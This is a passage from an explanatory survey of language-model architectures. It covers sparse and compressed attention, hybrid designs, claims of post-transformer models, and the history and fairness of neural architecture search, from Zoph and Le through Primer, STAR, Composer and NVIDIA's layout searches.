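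Selecting the top 16 is a yes-or-no step, so the usual training signal can't reach the indexer. Lai and colleagues train it separately to make its scores imitate the weights that full softmax attention gives to the selected tokens. In 109-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on 3 trillion tokens, they found the method about equal in quality to ordinary attention. At 1 million tokens, the sparse version did 28.4 times less attention computation per token, but the measured speedups were smaller, at 14.2 times for reading a prompt and 7.6 times for generating text. Part of the method's appeal was that it can reuse most of the existing software and hardware for softmax attention.

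DeepSeek had taken this route earlier. Verdict reports that the company introduced its own indexer in an experimental model in late 2025, that the savings let it roughly halve its prices, and that similar designs are now spreading among Chinese open-weight models.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) combines selection with compression. Some layers merge the keys and values of several neighbouring tokens into one entry and then select among the merged entries. Other layers compress far more heavily and attend to all the compressed entries. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), the smaller of the two V4 models has 21 layers that select 512 entries each and 20 layers that read a cache with one entry per 128 tokens. For a text of 1 million tokens, each of those 20 layers has about 7,800 entries.

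DeepSeek estimates that at this length the larger model, with 1.6 trillion weights, needs 27% of the computation and 10% of the cache of its predecessor, V3.2. DeepSeek calculated these figures rather than measuring them on real servers. V3.2 already used the indexer, so the saving in computation over full attention would be larger.

DeepSeek-V4 departs from the original design about as much as the hybrids do. It widens the residual stream into several parallel copies and mixes them with learned weights at each layer. DeepSeek nevertheless says the models retain the transformer architecture. On the scale of changes set out at the start, compressed attention counts as an invented component because no earlier block builds its entries this way. It doesn't remove attention, however.

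### Claims of a model beyond the transformer

A few developers claim to have gone further. Subquadratic, a small company in Miami, presented its SubQ model as a new class of language model whose computation does not grow with the square of the text's length, as it does with standard attention. Verdict reports that the company has since conceded that it did not train the model from scratch, and that a former OpenAI researcher judged it to be almost certainly an existing open model further trained to use sparse attention. The data firm Appen did confirm some of the company's results, namely near-perfect retrieval from texts of 6 and 12 million tokens and coding scores close to those of leading models.

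Subquadratic's distinctive claim for SubQ is that the work of selecting tokens grows only in proportion to the length of the text. The company's chief technology officer objects that DeepSeek's indexer scores the whole text for every new token, so its work grows with the square of the length. The objection is sound, and Lai and colleagues' formula for MiniMax's indexer contains the same quadratic term, although each of that indexer's scores takes little computation. Nobody has verified Subquadratic's claim about its own selection step, and good retrieval scores can't settle it, because they measure whether the model finds the right tokens, not how much work it does to find them.

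Pathway's BDH-CQ is a more radical departure. It stores what it has read in fixed-size arrays and works on a problem by repeating an internal loop many times instead of writing out its reasoning. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reports that the model solved almost 30% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a visual-pattern benchmark, with only 150 million weights and at most two attempts at each puzzle. A small OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna at its lowest setting, scored slightly higher at about 11 times the cost.

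The result seems solid, since two outside researchers reproduced it, including Łukasz Kaiser, who co-wrote *Attention Is All You Need*. But it's weak evidence that the design could replace the transformer, because many language models score far higher on the same puzzles, and the cost comparison is between a puzzle solver and a general-purpose system. Pathway plans to build a language model on the design and scale it to up to 600 billion weights. That would be a real test, which no design so different from the transformer has yet passed.

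Fujitsu makes a narrower claim for PHOTON, which compresses the tokens into a hierarchy of coarser summaries so that the model reads less from memory as it writes. Fujitsu emphasises the gain in throughput for a given amount of memory, which matters for cost but doesn't show whether the design would still work well in a model the size of K3 or DeepSeek-V4.

### Why attention has lasted

The best-supported explanation for keeping attention is recall. In the experiments with hybrids, restoring attention layers improves retrieval but barely changes most other scores. Recall explains why models need some attention, but if a quarter of the layers is enough, it can't explain why M2 and many other models kept full attention in every layer.

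Another explanation is that attention suits the available computers. Sara Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that research ideas often succeed because they fit the hardware and software of their time, not because they are better than the alternatives. Dubach applies this to the transformer, arguing that it beat recurrent networks because its calculations run in parallel on graphics processors. Modern linear attention can also train in parallel, so the argument explains the transformer's lead over today's rivals less well than its lead over those of 2017.

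The software for running trained models is a bigger obstacle now. Popular systems such as vLLM and SGLang rely on techniques that engineers designed mainly around softmax attention and its cache, as *KVBuffer* (2026) points out. In prefix caching, for example, a server reuses the stored keys and values for the opening text that many requests share. A linear layer has no separate entries for each token, so the server can resume only from a point where it saved a copy of the state.

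Speculative decoding raises a similar problem. A fast drafting component predicts several tokens ahead, and the main model checks them together and discards the wrong ones. A server with an ordinary cache can then delete the rejected tokens' entries, but one with a single running state has to restore an earlier copy. Designs that stay close to attention can also have this problem. *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026) describes how one form of the technique had to be reworked because each of V4's compressed entries depends on several tokens.

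These difficulties can cancel the theoretical savings. Linear attention becomes faster than full attention only from about 8,000 tokens onward, according to earlier work cited in *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026), and longer texts don't guarantee a speedup. In tests at 128K tokens, *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* found that a hybrid with sliding windows and another with linear attention generated text at 0.73 and 0.81 times the speed of full attention, respectively, while Kwai's own hybrid ran 2.3 times as fast as full attention. Kwai was testing rivals to its own design, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but they show how much speed depends on implementation.

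This obstacle is shrinking as developers publish the missing software. Moonshot released Kimi Linear with code for running KDA in vLLM, and released more of its infrastructure with K3. If poor software support was a main reason hybrids spread slowly, they should become more common as support improves. Their growth since 2025 is consistent with this.

The last explanation is that engineers have spent years tuning data, optimisers and training settings for transformers, so a new design starts at a disadvantage. This is plausible but hard to test. Sun observed that architectures respond differently to different data and optimisers, and that an experiment on last month's data might give the opposite result today. But Kimi Linear beat full attention with an identical training recipe, so the disadvantage can't be very large for hybrids that keep most of the transformer's structure. It could be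 much larger for a design like BDH-CQ, because far less of existing practice applies to it.

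## What did architecture search find before language models did the searching?

Researchers had been evolving small neural networks since at least the 1990s, but modern automated architecture search began in November 2016, some months before Vaswani and colleagues published the transformer. Over the next five years, search programs produced image classifiers that beat human designs and a transformer variant that needed less compute to train. They produced no competitive alternative to attention, and later tests showed that much of their apparent gain came from training recipes and from choices people had made before the search began.

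### A controller that learns from its results

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, started from the fact that a program can write down an architecture as a list of choices. A neural network that produces sequences can therefore produce architectures. Their network, which they called the controller, described an image classifier one choice at a time: the height of the filters in the first layer, their width, their number, and so on through the later layers. Each round of the search had four steps:

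1. The controller samples an architecture, drawing each choice from probabilities that depend on the choices before it.
2. The software builds that network and trains it from scratch.
3. The software measures the network's accuracy on images held back from training and turns it into a reward R.
4. It adjusts the controller's weights so that the same choices become more probable if R was above the recent average, and less probable if R was below it.

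The adjustment follows the direction

(R − b) · Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

where aₜ is the t-th choice, b is a running average of earlier results, and ∇ log P is the change in the controller's weights that raises the probability of that choice fastest. In the image experiments the reward was the accuracy cubed. Accuracies of 94% and 92% then give rewards of 0.83 and 0.78. If b is 0.80, the choices behind the first network become slightly more probable and those behind the second slightly less.

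This is reinforcement learning, which needs only a score and no formula for how the score depends on each choice. Every score requires a full training run. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 graphics processors. The best design misclassified 3.65% of the test images, compared with 3.74% for DenseNet, a comparable human design, and 3.46% for an improved DenseNet. The controller's original version of the best design misclassified 4.47%. Zoph and Le lowered that to 3.65% by adding 40 filters to every layer, which made the network about five times as large.

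Their second experiment is closer to the subject of language models. At the time, the standard component for text was the LSTM, a recurrent cell from 1997. A recurrent cell computes a new state h from the current input x and the previous state, and the LSTM also carries a second vector c as a memory. Zoph and Le let the controller fill in the formula. At each step it chose whether to add or multiply two vectors and which of four simple functions to apply to the result, and it also chose where to connect c. They give this small cell as an illustration:

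m = (W₃x) ⊙ (W₄h)

new h = sigmoid( ReLU(tanh(W₁x + W₂h) + c) ⊙ ReLU(m) )

new c = m

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, ReLU sets negative entries to zero, and tanh and sigmoid map every entry into a fixed range. The real search used larger formulas. About 6 × 10¹⁶ were possible, and the controller could try 15,000 of them, or about one in four trillion.

The best cell reached a perplexity of 62.4 on Penn Treebank, a small collection of text, against 66.0 for the best earlier model, but it had 54 million weights and the earlier model had 24 million. With 25 million weights, the new cell scored 64.0. When Zoph and Le replaced the LSTM in Google's translation system with this cell, translations improved by 0.5 points of BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations.

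This cell counts as an invented component by the test set out at the start, because its update rule was new. So automated search was producing invented components for language models before the transformer existed. But Zoph and Le had copied the memory vector from the LSTM into the search space themselves, and the first few steps of the winning cell resembled an LSTM.

### Evolution by tournament

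Later searches made the problem smaller. They looked for one or two modules, called cells, and stacked copies of them in an outer structure that people had fixed. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, used a space of this kind. Each cell has five steps, and each step takes two earlier results, applies a standard image operation to each, and adds them. Their search method needs no controller:

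1. Train 100 random architectures. These are the starting population.
2. Draw 25 of them at random and take the most accurate as the parent.
3. Copy the parent with one random change, such as a different operation or a different input to one step.
4. Train the copy from scratch and add it to the population.
5. Remove the oldest member of the population and return to step 2.

The new idea was the last step, which removed the oldest member of the population. The usual procedure removed the worst member of the sample. But training is noisy, so a mediocre architecture sometimes scores well by luck, and if it is never removed, it can keep producing offspring for the whole experiment. When every member is eventually removed because of its age, a design survives only by being copied and trained again, so it has to score well repeatedly.

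Each experiment trained 20,000 networks on 450 graphics processors in about seven days, or about 3,150 GPU days. Real and colleagues then enlarged the best design to 469 million weights and reached a record 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a much larger image benchmark. Much of that result was due to size, since the evolved network scored 82.8% with about 87 million weights, compared with 82.7% for the best network that reinforcement learning had found in the same search space.

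They also ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random sampling five times each under identical conditions, which was rare at the time. Evolution improved faster early on and produced networks that needed less computation, but it reached about the same final accuracy as reinforcement learning. Both did better than random sampling. The search space probably limited the final accuracy, since two such different methods got similar results.

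### Training all the candidates at once

Both methods train every candidate separately and then throw its weights away. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, avoided this by training a single network that contains all the candidates. Wherever a cell needs an operation, their network runs every operation on the list and mixes the outputs:

output = Σₒ pₒ · o(x), with p = softmax(α)

The sum runs over the candidate operations o. Each has a trainable number αₒ, and the softmax function, which attention also uses, turns these numbers into the proportions pₒ of the mixture. Because the proportions can change gradually, ordinary gradient descent can adjust them, so the architecture can be trained as another set of numbers.

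The software alternates between updating α to reduce the error on held-back data and updating the network's ordinary weights w to reduce the error on the training data. In principle, every change to α would require retraining w, but Liu and colleagues approximate the result with a single training step. At the end, the software keeps the operations with the largest proportions, deletes the rest, and trains the resulting network from scratch.

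*Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019) calls the large network a weight-sharing model, because all the candidate architectures inside it use the same weights. An earlier method, ENAS, had already combined weight sharing with a controller. Liu and colleagues compared the cost and quality of these searches on CIFAR-10, using networks of about 3 to 5 million weights:

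| Design | Search method | Search cost (GPU days) | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-A | Reinforcement learning | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| AmoebaNet-B | Evolution | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| ENAS | Controller with weight sharing | 0.5 | 2.89% |
| DARTS | Gradient descent | 4 | 2.76% |
| Best of 24 random designs | None | 4 | 3.29% |

DARTS came within about 0.2 percentage points of evolutionary search using roughly an 800th of the compute. The compute figures exclude the final training and, for DARTS, a day spent choosing between four runs.

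The shortcut has weaknesses. The software optimises a mixture of operations but delivers a network without the mixture, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the two may differ in quality. The method also needs the held-back data. When Liu and colleagues trained α and w alternately on the same data, the error rose to 4.16%, worse than random selection. And because the network runs every candidate operation at every position, the list of candidates has to be short. For images it had eight entries, including "no connection".

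### Searches that began with the transformer

*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) applied evolutionary search to the transformer. The search started with a population of transformer copies and scored candidates on translation. According to *Multi-Pass Transformer for Machine Translation* (2020), it found that a convolution path alongside the attention path worked better than attention alone. *AutoTrans* (2020) lists the Evolved Transformer's score on English-to-German translation as 28.4 BLEU, against 27.1 and 27.3 for two versions of the standard transformer, although the standard transformer's scores come from a separate paper. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) puts the cost of the search at up to $150,000, with 200 of Google's TPU chips.

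Methods that used less compute soon did about as well as the Evolved Transformer. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* applied the DARTS approach for about $1,250 a run and slightly beat the Evolved Transformer in three of four comparisons. *AutoTrans* reported comparable results with about a thousandth of the processor time. *Neural Architecture Search on Efficient Transformers and Beyond* (2022) describes several other ways to save compute, such as predicting which of two candidates is better instead of predicting a score for each.

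A more serious problem than the Evolved Transformer's price was that its designers compared candidates after the same number of training steps, regardless of how long each step took, when they should have compared them after the same amount of compute. The Evolved Transformer's layers contain fewer weights than transformer layers, so a network of the same total size needs more of them and runs more slowly. *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) compared the two designs by compute and found that the Evolved Transformer was ahead of the plain transformer in a small test with about 35 million weights. When models with 110 million weights were trained on a larger web dataset, the Evolved Transformer needed about 12% more compute than the plain transformer to reach the same quality.

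The search had also used building blocks that it could not change. It could choose where to place attention, for example, but not alter how attention worked, so the result was a rearrangement of existing parts. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) instead gave evolution only basic mathematical operations and used it to produce complete learning algorithms, including the procedure that trains the weights. Evolution produced simple neural networks. When algorithms were evolved directly on image tasks, the best ones included known techniques such as weight averaging and normalised gradients. Something like dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network to prevent memorisation) appeared when data was scarce.

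It is impressive that AutoML-Zero found these ideas starting from arithmetic, but people already knew them, and the tasks were very small. The result is evidence that a very open search space contains good designs, but much weaker evidence that a search can find unknown designs at the scale of a language model.

### Primer

In Primer, So and colleagues wrote one transformer layer as a program built from about 40 primitives, such as addition, logarithm and matrix multiplication. Attention wasn't a primitive, but the search could build it from primitives or take it apart. The search could mutate the program by inserting, deleting or swapping an instruction, or by changing one of its settings.

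Most programs in such an open search space don't work. When random programs of the same length as the transformer's were trained, 78% became numerically unstable within five minutes. Because of this, So and colleagues filled the initial population with copies of the transformer. They concluded from small trials that the search was not feasible otherwise.

The researchers scored each candidate by its perplexity after a fixed amount of training time, which corrected the earlier mistake. A change that slowed each step could still score better if the network learned enough more per step. The goal was to improve results after 24 hours of training on one chip, but the researchers used 7 hours as a proxy. They also stopped the worse half of the remaining candidates at each of four checkpoints, so the average candidate trained for 1.1 hours. The search tried about 25,000 candidates and used 1,146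 chip-days, about 21 times less than full training runs would have taken.

The winning program contained many changes, and So and colleagues then tested them one at a time. They attribute most of the gain to two. The first is in the feed-forward block, where the ReLU function max(0, z) became max(0, z)². An input of 3 now gives 9 instead of 3, and an input of 0.5 gives 0.25. The second is a small convolution after each of the query, key and value projections. For a key it computes

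k′ₜ = a₀kₜ + a₁kₜ₋₁ + a₂kₜ₋₂

with separate trained weights a₀, a₁ and a₂ for each entry of the vector. The key of a token thereby includes some information about the two tokens before it, so attention can presumably match short sequences more easily.

Both changes are small, and each adds an operation that was already on the list of primitives. Researchers had already studied functions like squared ReLU and used similar convolutions in transformers. But as far as So and colleagues knew, nobody had shown that such functions were useful in a transformer or put the convolutions where Primer puts them. Primer adjusts two existing components and leaves attention intact.

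The rest of the program was of mixed value. Having the queries and keys share some weights generally hurt performance. One addition worked only for texts of fixed length. Some instructions, such as multiplying a vector by −1.12, did nothing useful. So and colleagues recommend that engineers start with a plain transformer plus the two main changes, a version they call Primer-EZ, which sometimes beats the full Primer. People therefore did a good part of the discovery themselves, by working out which of the machine's changes mattered.

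How much Primer saves depends on the comparison:

| Text and setting | Weights | Compared with | Reduction in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short news sentences (the search task) | 35 million | Plain transformer | 1.7 times |
| Web text | 110 million | Plain transformer | 1.7 to 1.9 times |
| Web text, original T5 setup | 537 million | Google's T5 design | 4.2 times |
| Web text, original T5 setup | 537 million | Improved transformer | 2 times |
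| Setup similar to GPT-3 | 1.9 billion | Transformer with a smoother ReLU | 3 times |

The 4.2-fold saving in this table depends partly on how long the baseline was trained. A model of fixed size improves more and more slowly as it trains, so a long run makes the older design look wasteful. Researchers could inflate such a comparison by training the baseline for longer than necessary, as So and colleagues point out, and they copied a published setup to avoid choosing the length themselves. The T5 model took 15,700 chip-hours to reach its final quality, and Primer matched it in 3,800. But the improved transformer, which had three refinements by human researchers, matched it in 4,600, so most of the saving was available without any search. Primer's advantage over the improved transformer only became large with longer training, when it needed half the compute to match that model's best result.

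So and colleagues nevertheless calculate that, in the 1.9-billion-weight experiment alone, Primer saved about nine times as much computation as the search had used. But in an encoder-decoder, a transformer in which one part reads the input and the other writes the output, Primer's changes did no better overall than the improved transformer.

### How much of the gain came from searching?

While these systems were setting records, Li and Talwalkar's *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) reviewed papers from the leading conferences and found none whose results anyone could reproduce exactly from search to final evaluation. All but two reported only the best architecture, presumably from a single run of the search. Li and Talwalkar also proposed a simple alternative that samples architectures at random, stops the poor ones early, and averages the results over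 several runs.

*NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2019) describes this as an extremely competitive baseline and goes further. It reports that random designs did very well even without any selection among them. It therefore recommends measuring a search method by its improvement over the average random architecture from the same space, trained with the same recipe:

improvement = (accuracy of found design − average random accuracy) / average random accuracy

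The results in *DARTS* allow a rough version of this calculation. The best of 24 random designs was 96.71% accurate and the DARTS design was 97.24% accurate, an improvement of about half a percent. The recommended measure would give a somewhat higher number, because it uses the average random design, which is easier to beat than the best of 24, but the search would still account for very little of the final accuracy.

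The training recipe could matter more than the search. On Penn Treebank, the ENAS cell scored a perplexity of 63.1 with its inventors' code and 58.6 when Liu and colleagues trained it with their own recipe, an improvement of 4.5. With that same recipe, the best of eight random cells scored 59.4 and the DARTS cell 55.7, a difference of 3.7. The best random cell, helped by the newer recipe, also beat the cell from Zoph and Le's 15,000 candidates, which had scored 64.0 at a similar size.

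The LSTM that the searched cell was supposed to improve on also got better. By 2018, more careful tuning had brought LSTMs with 24 million weights down to a perplexity of 58.3 on Penn Treebank, where lower is better. Zoph and Le had tuned the learning rate, dropout and other settings for their winning cell after the search, but had taken its rivals' scores from earlier papers, so they were comparing a tuned new design with old designs that still had room for improvement. The DARTS cell beat the tuned LSTM on Penn Treebank but did worse on WikiText-2, a larger collection of text, where it scored 69.6 to the LSTM's 65.9. Liu and colleagues suggest that Penn Treebank may have been too small to search on.

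Random designs do well when people have filled the search space with good ones. In the standard image spaces, any combination of the listed operations gives a working network, because researchers chose the operations and the outer structure from designs that had already succeeded. In Primer's very different space, random programs mostly failed, and So and colleagues had to start the search from the transformer. In both cases, people supplied much of the knowledge in the final design.

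Human modifications of the transformer have also fared badly under independent testing. For *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang and colleagues (2021) reimplemented many published modifications in a single codebase, and most brought no meaningful improvement. A gain in one codebase can come from details such as default settings that happen to suit the new design. For this reason, So and colleagues tested Primer in three codebases, using the default settings for transformers and no extra tuning. Its advantage held up in all three, which makes Primer one of the better-supported results of the period, though its own inventors ran the tests.

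Scale is the other difficulty. Researchers often find that a model's error falls with training compute c approximately as

error = a · c^(−k)

where a and k are constants for a given architecture. If two architectures have the same k, the better one saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If k differs, their order can reverse. Suppose one design has a = 10 and k = 0.05, and another has a = 11 and k = 0.06. The second is 10% worse at c = 1 but pulls ahead once c exceeds about 14,000. A search that scores candidates at c = 1 would discard it.

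So and colleagues found roughly equal values of k for Primer and the transformer in models of 23 to 385 million weights, so the ranking was stable over that range. But Tay and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022) that the best of several architectures at one scale need not be the best at another. Primer's much wider feed-forward block, for example, improved results dramatically at about 35 million weights, the size used in the search, but So and colleagues left it out of their later tests because it helped less in larger models.

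### Four conditions for a fair test

These failures suggest four conditions that a comparison between a machine-found architecture and the transformer should meet.

A fair comparison first requires equal compute, measured in training time on the same hardware or in total operations. The Evolved Transformer showed that an equal number of steps or weights isn't enough. A comparison between search methods should also include random sampling with the same budget.

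The second is equal tuning. Researchers should either put the same effort into finding good training settings for both designs or train both with settings that nobody adjusted for the new one. The baseline should also be the best current transformer, because if it is the 2017 version, several years of human improvements can be mistaken for gains from the search.

The third condition is repeated runs, which matter more as a search tries more candidates. Suppose 100 designs are equally good, but chance in training moves their error rates by about 0.1 percentage points. The best of the 100 will then appear about 0.25 points better than it is, which is more than the gap between DARTS and AmoebaNet-B in the table above. Retraining the winner from new random starting weights removes this bias. Repeating the whole search is a separate check that takes more compute and shows whether the method reliably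 finds good designs.

The fourth is more than one scale, preferably enough of them to estimate whether the advantage grows or shrinks.

Primer comes closest to meeting all four criteria. It is weakest on repetition, because So and colleagues repeated their small training runs but evidently not the largest ones. Its largest models had 1.9 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has about 1,500 times as many.

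Even a search that met all four conditions could select only for what its test measured. Primer's candidates trained on sentences of at most 64 tokens. At that length, attention takes little compute and a fixed-size memory loses little information. Removing attention would therefore have brought almost no benefit, and the score would barely have reflected the resulting loss of recall, which is why large models have kept attention ever since.

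## What do searches that rearrange known components find?

The spread of hybrids, which mix full attention with components that need less compute, gave architecture search the new problem of choosing which component each layer uses. If each of 32 layers can use full attention, sliding-window attention or linear attention, there are 3³², or about 1.9 × 10¹⁵, possible layouts. Testing them all at one per second would take 59 million years, and a useful test takes much longer than a second.

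Some recent searches train many very small networks and enlarge the best layout. Others start from a large pretrained transformer and replace some of its attention layers, so they never have to train a candidate from scratch. The winning layouts in the main systems so far, from Liquid AI, NVIDIA and Meta, all contain attention, though often much less than a transformer does.

### Evolving a layout from scratch

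In Primer's search space, most random programs failed to train. Liquid AI, which builds small models for phones and other devices, wanted a space where random changes rarely break the network. Thomas, Parnichkun and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, built one from the observation that attention and most of its alternatives share a general form:

yᵢ = Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ(x) xⱼ

A layer computes the output yᵢ for token i from the vectors xⱼ of the tokens j. The term Tᵢⱼ, which the layer computes from the text, determines what token i takes from token j. Tᵢⱼ contains a softmax weight in attention, the plain product of a query and a key in linear attention, and a filter weight that depends on the distance i − j in a gated convolution. In a feed-forward block, Tᵢⱼ is zero unless i = j, because the block processes each token separately. Any of these units can go in any position, and most of the candidates trained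 stably.

Thomas and colleagues wrote each layout as a string of digits, which they call a genome. Each unit gets five digits, one for its type and four that specify which units share weights or intermediate results, and how. In the genome 21211–31112–21221–32112, the two units of type 2 share some weights, and the two units of type 3 reuse the same intermediate results. Attention blocks that share results this way can use one set of keys and values, so the cache has to hold only one copy.

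The search keeps 16 genomes at a time. In each round, the software:

1. builds and trains each network, then scores it on perplexity and, depending on the goal, on its number of weights or the size of its cache;
2. chooses parents by drawing a few genomes at random and taking the best;
3. cuts two parents at two random points and exchanges the pieces;
4. changes some digits at random;
5. repairs any genome that makes no sense, such as one in which attention shares its keys with a convolution.

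Each candidate had 24 units and about 125 million weights, and trained on 1.3 billion tokens. Over 18 rounds, the search tried about 300 candidates, a tiny fraction of the search space. The first population already included simple hybrids of known types.

Thomas and colleagues then trained the finalists from scratch on 5 billion tokens and compared them with a transformer and a hand-designed Mamba hybrid trained on the same data. Each of the evolved rows below covers four designs:

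| Design | Cache at 4,096 tokens | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 150 MB | 48.8% |
| Hand-designed Mamba hybrid | 25 MB | 49.5% |
| Evolved for quality only | 82–120 MB | 50.8–51.0% |
| Evolved for quality and few weights | 63–151 MB | 49.7–50.4% |
| Evolved for quality and a small cache | 16–23 MB | 49.5–50.2% |

The cache sizes roughly indicate how much attention the search used. An ordinary attention block in these networks stores 2 × 768 × 4,096 numbers of 2 bytes each, or 12.6 MB, so the transformer's cache is equivalent to 12 such blocks and the hybrid's to about two. When quality was the only goal, the evolutionary search produced networks with caches equivalent to 6.5 to 9.5 blocks. It removed most of this cache only when the score penalised cache size, and even then the smallest cache was equivalent to more than one block, though a little of it may be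 the fixed states of recurrent units.

Thomas and colleagues enlarged one of the cache-saving designs to 1.1 billion weights and trained it on 40 billion tokens. Its cache took 86 MB, compared with 136 MB for the Mamba hybrid and 805 MB for the transformer. Its average benchmark score was 59.0%, the same as the hybrid's, while the transformer scored 57.4%. So at this size, the search produced a design with a smaller cache than the hand-designed hybrid but no better quality. The benchmarks, which are mostly short questions, barely test recall.

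A small cache doesn't guarantee a fast model. When designing its released LFM2 models, Liquid AI measured the speed and memory use of candidates on the kind of processor found in phones. The smaller LFM2 models have 16 blocks, six with attention and ten with short gated convolutions. This fits the earlier experiments, where the search for quality and few weights also favoured short gated convolutions and attention with shared keys and values.

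LFM2's weights are public, so anyone can test how well the models perform. Measuring how much the search contributed is harder, because it requires a second model with the same training but a layout that didn't come from a search. Outsiders therefore mostly have to rely on Liquid AI's own claims about the search's contribution.

### Fewer attention layers, in a better order

Meta's *Composer* (Acun, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) addresses the narrower question of how to order attention and feed-forward blocks, which alternate in a standard transformer. It counts each block as a separate layer, so the 1-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 has 32 layers, 16 of them attention. *Composer* searched networks of 6 and 16 layers, which have 64 and 65,536 possible layouts respectively.

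Their search method was Bayesian optimisation. A statistical model predicts the accuracy of untested layouts from the results so far, along with the uncertainty of each prediction, and the software uses both to pick the next layout to train. Composer doesn't simply accept the best layout at the end. It takes a group of high-scoring candidates and uses the most common choice at each position, which should cancel out some of the luck in individual training runs. With A for attention and M for a feed-forward block, the results were:

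6 layers: 2A + 4M

16 layers: 2A + 5M + 2A + 3M + 1A + 3M

Composer scales both layouts up to a billion weights. It stacks copies of the shorter one, which gives 27 layers, 9 of them attention. In the longer one, it lengthens each run of identical layers in proportion, which gives 29 layers, 10 of them attention. Both models have fewer attention layers than Llama, so their caches are 1.69 times smaller on average.

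Finding a reliable proxy was difficult. Acun and colleagues first shrank both the models and the data, training models with 4 million weights on about 100 million tokens of web text. The resulting layout was only slightly better than Llama's, and its advantage decreased with more training. Searching with larger candidates produced a good layout but took more than 25 GPU days. Synthetic puzzles about manipulating tokens worked well with less than an eighth of that compute, perhaps because very small models can learn them. Reducing the candidates' width also helped. When the networks were shallow but kept their full width, the search selected 3A + 3M, which performed worse at a billion weights.

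STAR and Composer report different results from designing a small block and stacking it to build the full model. STAR found that evolving a block of 8 units and stacking it worked worse than evolving all 24 units together, while Composer's stacked 6-layer block did as well as anything else it found. Both results could be right because the search spaces are so different.

Acun and colleagues compared their layouts with earlier ones by training them all from scratch with about a billion weights, on the same 37.5 billion tokens:

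| Layout | Attention to feed-forward | Loss | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1:1 | 2.80 | 58.7% |
| Sandwich Transformer | 1:1 | 2.77 | 59.9% |
| 1A + 2M, repeated | 1:2 | 2.81 | 59.0% |
| Composer, stacked | 1:2 | 2.77 | 60.8% |
| Composer, stretched | about 1:2 | 2.77 | 60.8% |

A drop of 0.03 in the loss lowers perplexity by about 3%, which is a real but modest gain. The order of the layers seems to matter as well as the ratio, since repeating 2A + 4M improved the loss over Llama and repeating 1A + 2M did not. The Sandwich Transformer, a layout published in 2020 with a run of attention layers at the start and a run of feed-forward layers at the end, reached the same loss as Composer's designs, so the improvement in loss was available without the search. The search did find something useful, since Composer's designs were about a point more accurate and needed fewer attention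 layers.

Composer meets the conditions for a fair test better than most. Acun and colleagues gave the rival layouts equal training, tested models from 350 million to 8 billion weights, and included five random layouts. Composer's layout beat all five, although three of them did fairly well. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.97 between how layouts ranked in the small search and how they ranked at a billion weights. This correlation is limited evidence because it covers layouts from only five points in the ranking, including one with no attention and one with only attention. The best single candidate from the small search also did worse at a billion weights than the layout from the majority vote.

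The layout without attention had a very high loss, above 5, because nothing else in the search space could pass information between tokens. Acun and colleagues therefore have evidence that a transformer can work with fewer attention layers, but no evidence about whether another component could replace attention.

### Editing a trained transformer

NVIDIA's searches start from a trained model. For each layer, its Puzzle system builds a library of replacements that need less memory or computation, such as attention with fewer key-value heads or no attention at all, and trains each one to imitate the original layer. It then scores each replacement by how much that one swap worsens the model's performance, and picks the combination with the best total score that fits within a limit on memory or running time. NVIDIA used Puzzle to turn the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 into a Nemotron model with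 51 billion weights, which it released.

Adding up separate scores is fast, but it ignores interactions between layers. Suppose two attention layers both look up names in the text. Replacing either one does little harm because the other still does the job, so both replacements score well, but replacing both destroys the ability. *DASH* (2026) therefore argues against assembling layouts from isolated layer scores. Like DARTS, it uses gradient descent to adjust the choice of operation across all the layers, which it reports takes minutes on a single graphics processor.

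Jet-Nemotron, also from NVIDIA, handles interactions differently. According to *Super Apriel* (2026), which describes a similar system, Jet-Nemotron freezes the feed-forward blocks of a trained transformer and searches only over where to place full, sliding-window and linear attention. Like DARTS, it trains one large network whose weights the candidates share, but it picks options at random during training. Scoring a candidate then requires no further training.

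That still leaves 3²⁸, or about 2.3 × 10¹³, possible layouts for a 28-layer model. Jet-Nemotron uses beam search, which keeps a short list of the best partial layouts, extends each by one decision, and again keeps only the best. The resulting 2-billion-weight model uses full attention in only 2 of its 28 layers and sliding windows in another 2.

Beam search can discard a partial layout that would have led to a good complete layout. *Super Apriel* instead uses a formula that estimates a layout's quality from the contributions of individual layers and groups of layers, then finds the layout with the highest estimate among all those within the resource limit. That layout may not be the best one if the formula's estimates are inaccurate.

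*JetViT* (2026), a search on an image model, shows most clearly what happens when full attention is removed. The best mixture of linear and sliding-window attention performed worse than the original model, but restoring full attention in just two blocks was enough to match it. When the search could use only linear and full attention, the model needed more full-attention blocks, so sliding-window attention can evidently replace some of the full attention.

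The new layers learned from a model with attention in every layer, by imitating its outputs or inheriting its weights, so these low counts don't show that a network with two full-attention layers could have learned the same things from scratch. *Super Apriel* cites earlier work that used the weights of trained attention layers as the starting point for recurrent ones, which made the conversion cheap enough for a university laboratory, not counting the cost of the original training. NVIDIA's results do suggest that a trained transformer has more attention than it needs, but this still has to be tested on long texts, where MiniMax's converted hybrid fell well behind.

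### Letting language-model agents choose the layouts

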